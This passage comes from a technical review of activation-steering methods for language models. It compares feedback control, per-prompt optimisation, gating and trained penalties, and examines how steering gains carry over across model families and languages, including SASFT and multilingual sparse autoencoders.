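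Half of the 12 tests per model strengthened a trait, and half suppressed a trait that a prompt had asked for. Steering the three heads did best in 11 of the 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of the 12 on Llama. The three exceptions on Llama involved strengthening evil, sycophancy or hallucination. For hallucination, steering the residual stream after attention scored 56.3, compared with 38.5 for the heads. That comparison is hard to interpret because the coherence rating penalises made-up facts, which are what the steering was meant to produce.

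The same study casts doubt on the quality checks used in the tests of adaptive strength. When Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen's residual stream, MMLU accuracy changed by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where coherence had collapsed. Perplexity didn't reliably reveal the collapse either, so a method that gates steering or adapts its strength could do well on both measures and still produce bad text.

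The method requires finding the heads again for each new model. Izawa and colleagues found similar heads in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but those heads were spread over several layers, which may make them harder to steer as a group.

### Feedback control and optimisation for each prompt

Corrections can also take account of what earlier ones achieved. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, borrow a standard method from engineering, the PID controller, and apply it from layer to layer. The error eₖ is the difference between the mean target activation at layer k and the mean activation that steering has produced so far. In discrete form, the controller sets the push to

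uₖ = K_p eₖ + K_i Σ eⱼ + K_d (eₖ − eₖ₋₁),

with the sum running over all layers up to k. The proportional term corrects the current error. The integral term adds up past errors, so a small error that persists eventually gets a larger correction. The derivative term reacts to how fast the error is changing and limits overshoot. If the errors at three layers are 6, 4 and 3, and the constants are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the push at the third layer is 1.5 + 1.3 − 0.2 = 2.6.

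Nguyen and colleagues show that difference-of-means steering corresponds to the proportional term alone, which leaves a lasting error. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the integral term removed this error but overshot, and the derivative term reduced the overshoot. But the method averages errors over training examples and calculates its vectors in advance, so it doesn't react to the text as the model writes it. A smaller error in the activations also doesn't guarantee better text.

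MISVO, the minimally invasive steering method described earlier, adapts to the prompt. Entesari and colleagues compared their KL-based penalty with alternatives on 100 prompts, using a 1.2-billion-parameter model. They measured divergence from the unsteered model on texts the unsteered model had written.

| Method | Best reward | Length of vectors | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-based penalty | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
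| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| Length penalty | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
| Best of 256 unsteered answers | 8.89 | – | – |

The KL-based penalty reduced the divergence by 71% compared with no penalty, and the reward was slightly higher. The length penalty almost eliminated the divergence, but it also almost eliminated the benefit of steering, perhaps because its weight was too high. The same reward model guided the search and scored the results, so part of the gain may come from exploiting its flaws. The study's diversity score counts repeated word sequences within an answer, so it doesn't measure whether different answers to a prompt became more alike.

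This correction also takes by far the most computation. It effectively trains a new intervention for every prompt. In the main experiments, the search generated 256 answers per prompt for the two smaller models and 1,024 for the two larger ones.

### Compared with trained regularisation

The toxicity experiments in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* directly compare a gate added afterwards with joint training that includes a penalty, using the same models and target. Neither was consistently better. The experiments didn't test LinEAS trained with the control penalty but without a gate, so we can't tell from them how much a penalty alone would achieve. Vogels et al. and Izawa et al. compared their corrections only with other ways of steering, not with vectors trained to preserve text quality.

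The practical requirements of the corrections differ widely.

| Correction | Preparation beyond an ordinary vector | Extra work during generation | Main settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and projection limits | None | Negligible | Permitted range, strength |
| Bernoulli sparse steering | None | None | Share of tokens, strength |
| Dynamic Activation Composition | None | Extra runs of the model for each token | Share of probability to compare |
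| In-Distribution Steering | Prompts sorted by the model's own behaviour | A short calculation per token and layer | None per target in the tests |
| Gate | 32 neutral sentences and a classifier per layer | Negligible | Overall strength |
| Style modulation heads | A search for the heads in each model | None | Strength |
| Minimally invasive steering | A reward function | 256 to 1,024 answers per prompt | Penalty weight, learning rate |

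Training doesn't always take much compute by comparison. LinEAS used 64 sentences and 150 training steps here, while KL-then-steer took about 12 hours. A trained vector also adds almost no compute to each answer. If a correction doubles generation time, the added time exceeds 12 hours of training once the model has written text that would otherwise have taken more than 12 hours to generate.

A more basic limitation is that gates, caps and adaptive strengths mostly change how far an activation moves along a given vector, not the vector's direction. In the earlier example of two steps with the same KL divergence, changing the strength can't turn the worse step into the better one. Training can find the better direction. Choosing particular heads can also change the direction, because it leaves out the contributions of the other heads.

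Training can improve the steering direction and a gate controls when it is used, so the two should work well together. The LinEAS results support this. Adding a gate to the trained maps cut the remaining toxicity by 18% on the larger Qwen model, 59% on the smaller one and 65% on Gemma, within the same limits on perplexity and MMLU. Izawa and colleagues also expect that their choice of heads can be combined with adaptive strength, but they leave that for future work.

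## Do the gains from training hold across model families and languages?

Most of the training experiments described above covered one or two model families and English text. A steering vector can't be moved from one family to another, because a direction in Gemma's activation space has no meaning in Llama's. A gain from training therefore holds across families if repeating the same training in each one gives a similar improvement. Languages allow a harder test, because a vector trained on English examples can also steer answers in Korean or Spanish.

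### What a decisive test would need

The core of such a test is a pair of training runs that differ only in the penalty. Both runs use the same target, examples, layer and number of steps, and the experimenter repeats the pair in several model families and from several random starting points. The next step is to trace each vector's frontier, its best stability at each level of control, in several languages and take the difference:

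G(c) = S₁(c) − S₀(c),

where S₁ is the frontier with the penalty and S₀ the frontier without it. Suppose that in English, at a concept rating of 1, fluency is 1.8 with the penalty and 1.6 without it, so G = 0.2. If both vectors reach a rating of 1 in Hindi with a fluency of 1.5, G is 0 there. Control has carried over to Hindi, but the gain from the penalty has vanished. A study that reported only control would miss this.

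G needs to be calculated separately for fluency and diversity, because a penalty can protect one and not the other. With three families, two objectives and three starting points, the test requires 18 training runs per target. If all the vectors come from English examples, adding languages means generating and rating more text but doesn't require more training runs.

None of the studies discussed here meets these conditions. Jin and colleagues removed a penalty from FLAS, but only on a Gemma 2 model, and He and colleagues removed the language-modelling loss from SAE-SSV only on Llama 3.1. Supervised Transcoder Replacement covered two model families but did not test a version without its protective term. The remaining evidence is partial. Some studies vary the language but not the penalty, and one varies the penalty in three families but doesn't steer the resulting models.

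### English-trained steering in four other languages

Yang and colleagues included a cross-lingual test in SteerScope. They fitted each method to English examples, chose its strength on English prompts, and then applied it unchanged to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish versions of the same prompts. For most methods, the test covers 50 concepts with 20 prompts per concept in each language. The main result is a retention score:

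R = ΔO(other languages) / ΔO(English),

where ΔO is how far steering raises the harmonic mean of the concept, relevance and fluency ratings above the unsteered model's score in the same language. The numerator is an average over the four languages. RePS, for example, raised the harmonic mean of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model by 0.633 in English and by 0.363 elsewhere, so R = 0.57.

In the table, each pair of figures gives English first and the average of the other languages second.

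| Method | Gain in concept rating (2B) | Loss of fluency (2B) | R (2B) | Gain in concept rating (9B) | Loss of fluency (9B) | R (9B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.08 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.95 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.92 | 1.41 / 1.42 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.96 |
| RePS | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.17 / 0.43 | 0.57 | 1.39 / 1.34 | 0.14 / 0.21 | 0.76 |
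| HyperSteer | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.16 / 0.45 | 0.57 | 1.25 / 1.32 | 0.09 / 0.20 | 0.76 |
| FLAS | 1.06 / 0.47 | 0.15 / 0.28 | 0.43 | 1.15 / 1.01 | 0.18 / 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.26 / 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.14 / 0.20 | 0.88 |

Control mostly carried over from English to the other languages. The clear exception is FLAS on the smaller model, which kept less than half of its English gain. Text quality carried over less well. On the smaller model, 13 methods had a large enough effect in English for a stable ratio. Of these, 9 lost more fluency in the other languages than in English, and 11 lost more relevance. On the larger model, 10 of 15 methods lost more fluency and 14 lost more relevance.

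Those counts include two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning. Among the activation methods alone, fluency loss grew for seven of nine on the smaller model and nine of eleven on the larger one. A-PSR and its single-layer version, S-PSR, were the exceptions on both models. Both compute the steering strength from each token's activation, so they may steer less where an activation differs from the English ones, but no experiment tested this.

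The concepts account for only part of the growth in fluency loss. On the smaller model, the meaningless vector made from shuffled labels lowered fluency by 0.004 points in English and 0.038 in the other languages. Perhaps steering disrupts the model's Korean more easily than its English. The extra losses were also much smaller on the 9-billion-parameter model, which fits this explanation, but two sizes of one model family are weak evidence for it.

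Retention (R) can fall below 1 just because the model writes worse Korean than English, even without steering. Subtracting the unsteered answer's harmonic mean does little to correct for this, because an unsteered answer rarely mentions the target concept and so its harmonic mean is usually zero in every language. Suppose a steered English answer is rated 2, 2 and 2, and a steered Korean answer is rated 2, 2 and 1, where the 1 is the fluency of the model's ordinary Korean. The harmonic means are 2 and 1.5, so R is 0.75, although steering hasn't reduced fluency. The separate losses in the table avoid this problem because they compare each rating with the unsteered rating in the same language.

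Retention ratios also make weak methods look better than they are. On the larger model, the linear probe's direction had the highest retention, at 1.23, because its gain in the harmonic mean rose from 0.21 in English to 0.26 in the other languages. HyperSteer's gain fell from 0.91 to 0.70 but was still far more useful than the probe's.

The ratings may also hide lapses into English. With the fixed one-sentence prompt, the larger model's fluency in the other languages was 0.12 higher than without steering. That prompt puts an English instruction before a question in another language, such as Korean, so the model may have answered some questions in English.

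### Trained and untrained methods compared

If training produced vectors that avoid damage in general, changing the language should add less to the fluency loss of trained methods than to that of the others. The averages below are calculated from the complete results and cover all 19 activation methods, including those too weak for a retention score. Eleven learn their intervention, and the other eight take it from activation statistics or an SAE. The English figure again comes first.

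| Methods | Model | Gain in concept rating | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 2B | 0.70 / 0.62 | 0.39 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.35 |
| Untrained | 2B | 0.15 / 0.16 | 0.18 / 0.35 | 0.23 / 0.37 |
| Trained | 9B | 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.40 / 0.61 | 0.18 / 0.24 |
| Untrained | 9B | 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.22 / 0.38 | 0.16 / 0.20 |

Trained methods kept almost all of their added control when the language changed. They also kept their better trade-off, losing about as much fluency as untrained methods while steering several times as strongly. But the fluency loss grew by about the same amount in both groups on the smaller model (0.16 and 0.15 points), and by slightly more for trained methods on the larger one. Training on English examples therefore doesn't seem to give extra protection against fluency loss in other languages.

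This comparison is between trained and untrained methods, so it doesn't test the effect of adding a penalty to training. Only two of the trained methods have a relevant explicit penalty. ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detecting and steering a concept, has a sparsity penalty, and FLAS has the term that keeps its concepts apart. On the larger model, their fluency losses grew by 0.11 and 0.13 points, about twice the average for trained methods. This doesn't show that the penalties were harmful, because nobody ran the same methods without them. Neither penalty measures fluency, let alone fluency in Korean, so there was little reason to expect either to protect it.

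The gain from training can also differ between models in the same family. SSV, a vector trained to make example answers likely, raised the concept rating by 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model but by only 0.19 on the larger one. Yang and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of training passes for both, which may have suited the smaller model better. A decisive test would need to tune training separately for each model. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of a bad learning rate for a difference between families.

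### Sparse autoencoders trained on many languages

Another possible remedy is changing the training data instead of the objective. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compares two sets of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. One set was trained on English Wikipedia and the other on an even mix of 21 languages, with the same architecture, number of training steps and settings. Each training run used about 123 million tokens.

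The experiment then steered the output language. Each steering vector was the difference between the mean feature strengths for one language and those for the others. The model received an English sentence and an instruction to translate it, written in German for example, while the steering pushed the output towards another language, such as Arabic. A classifier checked the output language, and COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, compared the output with the source and a reference translation. A smaller test used 108 English articles with summaries in five languages and scored the generated summaries with LaSE, a measure of similarity in meaning across languages.

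The table shows the English-only autoencoder first and the multilingual one second.

| Model and layer | Task | Output in the intended language (%) | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, layer 14 | Translation | 52.2 / 54.4 | 73.2 / 73.6 |
| Llama 3.1, layer 15 | Translation | 60.9 / 57.0 | 71.6 / 73.3 |
| Gemma 2, layer 14 | Summaries | 42.9 / 48.3 | 15.8 / 16.6 |
| Llama 3.1, layer 15 | Summaries | 44.5 / 30.5 | 27.2 / 30.5 |
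| Llama 3.1, layer 13 | Summaries | 59.3 / 66.3 | 27.5 / 24.9 |

The gains from multilingual training hold only loosely across Gemma and Llama. On Gemma, language control and text quality both improved a little. On Llama, translation quality rose more than it did on Gemma, but the model wrote in the intended language less often. Llama's summaries gained quality and lost language control at layer 15, and did the reverse at layer 13, so its improvement looks partly like a shift along the trade-off. The paper reports the gains as consistent and smaller on Llama than on Gemma, although it states the opposite order in one appendix caption.

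Training on more languages may account for little of the improvement over existing autoencoders. At layer 14 of Gemma, the publicly available autoencoder had a translation score of 61.8, and the new one trained only on English scored 73.2. Adding 20 languages raised the score by another 0.4 points. The steering strength was the same for every autoencoder, 100 for Gemma and 5 for Llama, so differences in vector length could explain some of these gaps.

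More varied data can cancel side effects that differ between languages, while a penalty on changed predictions can reduce side effects that languages share. Suppose an English vector for a target is (4, 3), where the first coordinate carries the target and the second is an English pattern that disrupts other languages. If the corresponding Spanish vector is (4, −3), averaging the two gives (4, 0), which removes the disruption without a penalty. But if the disruptive part accompanies the target in every language, both vectors are (4, 3) and so is their average. A penalty could then shrink the second coordinate. English data would be enough if the damage shows up in English text, but the penalty would need Spanish text to detect damage that appears only in Spanish.

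### Choosing layers and strengths for each model and language

The same paper proposes a way to choose the layer before steering, which would help in comparing model families. At each layer, it builds one vector per language and calculates the correlations between them. The largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, as a share of the sum of all eigenvalues, measures how much the languages have in common. For two languages with a correlation of 0.6, the eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, so the share is 0.8. The rule selects layers where the share is about one half, which were layers 14 and 23 in Gemma and layers 13 to 15 in Llama. This narrows the choice, but the selected layers can still perform differently. With the multilingual autoencoder, Gemma's translation score was 73.6 at layer 14 and 58.2 at layer 23.

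Steering strength also needs adjusting. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (Wang and Koehn, 2026) used SAE features for a language to improve answers to multiple-choice questions in that language, without training anything. On a test of everyday cause and effect in nine languages, average accuracy rose by 11.3 percentage points in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and by 3.3 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The Gemma gain fell to 4.8 points when all languages shared one strength, so using a single strength can hide most of a method's effect. The test did not measure fluency, because Wang and Koehn scored only the probabilities of the answer labels.

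Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, avoid some of this tuning. They train a classifier to recognise languages from activations, then apply the smallest push that raises the classifier's probability for the intended language to a threshold, or no push if the activation is already past it. On most of the eight models they tested in English, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese, the method did at least as well as difference of means, with much less tuning. It limits the size of the push by a rule, rather than by training the vector or the model with a penalty on bad text.

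Michaelov and colleagues measure quality in a way that would suit a decisive test better than most. An output counts as a success only if it is in the right language, is closer in meaning to a correct story ending than to an incorrect one, and is well formed. To check that it is well formed, they calculate perplexity with a model that counts short word sequences, because a neural language model may assign repetitive text too low a perplexity. An output passes if its log-perplexity is at most two standard deviations above the average for unsteered text in that language. But there is no lower limit, so a loop of common phrases could still pass.

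### Penalising language features during fine-tuning

*SASFT* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a controlled test of a penalty across model families, though it addresses a different problem. The researchers wanted to stop models from slipping into an unwanted language, such as a few Chinese characters in an Arabic answer. They found that the activation of a sparse autoencoder's Chinese feature typically rises over the tokens before such a slip. Subtracting the feature's direction during generation made slips rarer, but they considered this impractical because the subtraction has to be large, which may harm the model's other abilities.

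SASFT instead teaches the model to keep the feature low by itself:

1. For each SAE feature, calculate the average activation on text in the unwanted language and subtract the average over other languages. The features with the largest differences belong to that language.
2. Fine-tune the model on ordinary examples, with the usual cross-entropy loss.
3. On text in other languages, add λ × Σ max(0, f − m), summed over the chosen features.

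Here f is the feature's value before the encoder sets negative results to zero, and m is the feature's average value in the language of the text. If m = −2 and a Chinese feature has values of −3, −1 and 4 on three English tokens, the penalties are 0, 1 and 6. With a threshold of zero, only the last token would be penalized. On the smaller Gemma model, a threshold of zero raised the rate of slips into Russian from 0.57% to 0.90%, while a threshold of m lowered it to 0.22%.

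Deng and colleagues trained five base models from three families on datasets of two sizes, with Chinese, Russian and Korean as the unwanted languages. Ordinary fine-tuning and SASFT used the same settings apart from the penalty. The table gives the percentage of answers that slipped into the unwanted language for the larger dataset, first without the penalty and then with it.

| Model | Into Chinese | Into Russian | Into Korean |
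|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 0.74 / 0.42 | 0.57 / 0.22 | 3.45 / 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 0.78 / 0.41 | 0.12 / 0.01 | 0.81 / 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 1.16 / 0.28 | 0.67 / 0.28 | 0.57 / 0.46 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion) | 0.81 / 0.22 | 0.19 / 0.03 | 0.36 / 0.00 |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 0.96 / 0.66 | 0.16 / 0.07 | 0.43 / 0.07 |

The penalty reduced slips into the unwanted language in all 30 combinations of model, language and dataset size, and by more than half in 23 of them. The reduction was consistent across three model families, although most of the rates were below 1% to begin with. The penalty usually did better than reinforcement learning that rewarded staying in the right language, and better than penalizing the probabilities of the unwanted language's tokens.

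The effect was weakest on Llama, with an average reduction of 51%, compared with 56% to 82% in the other models. For Llama, Deng and colleagues used a public set of autoencoders called Llama Scope. *Multilingual Steering by Design* reports that these autoencoders separate languages poorly, even less well than the model's own activations do. Since a penalty on features can only be as precise as the features, the apparent difference between model families may come from the autoencoders.

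Performance on other tasks hardly changed. Deng and colleagues tested the models trained on the smaller Chinese dataset on seven benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, programming, translation and mathematics. Of the 35 scores, 19 rose with the penalty, 15 fell and one stayed the same. The average change was slightly positive for Gemma and Llama and slightly negative for both Qwen models, but without error bars, differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The largest drop was 2.9 points, for the larger Qwen model on a test of choosing plausible continuations.

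SASFT shows that training with a penalty on internal features can change what models in several families write without much harm to their abilities. It doesn't show that steering would then harm text quality any less, because nobody steered the models after training. With no steering strength to vary, there is no trade-off curve to compare.

The evidence on text quality is narrow too. Fewer stray Chinese characters make an Arabic answer easier to read, but the check only identifies writing systems, so it can't detect English words in a Spanish answer or awkward Arabic. The translation benchmark comes closest to measuring the quality of generated text, and its score fell in four of the five models, by 0.02 to 1.18 points. The main results don't include diversity, although a model could in principle avoid foreign characters by using safer and more uniform phrasing.

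*Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents sparse autoencoders for seven Qwen models, takes a more direct approach to degeneration. Endless repetition is rare in normal output, so reinforcement learning has few bad examples to learn from. The Qwen Team therefore steers features linked to repetition to produce such examples on purpose, and trains the model against them. This penalises loops in text the model has generated, which KL-then-steer and Supervised Transcoder Replacement don't do. Future work could test whether a model trained this way also resists loops under other kinds of steering, and whether the method works outside the Qwen family.

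### Coverage of the evidence

The table includes studies from earlier sections where they help show which combinations are missing. Only FLAS, SAE-SSV and SASFT directly compare results with and without the penalty.

| Study | Penalty or other remedy | Families | Languages | Fluency measure | Diversity measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Term that keeps concepts apart (FLAS) | Gemma 2 | English | Yes | No |
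| He and colleagues | Language-modelling loss (SAE-SSV) | Llama 3.1 for the comparison without it | English | Rate of disordered text | Only in the main experiments |
| Yu and colleagues | KL penalties on a replacement component | Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 | English | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Trained and untrained steering methods | Gemma 2 | Five | Yes | No |
| *Multilingual Steering by Design* | Multilingual data for SAEs | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 | 21 | Only through translation and summary scores | No |
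| Deng and colleagues | Penalty on language features (SASFT) | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 | Slips into Chinese, Russian and Korean | Only slips and translation scores | No |
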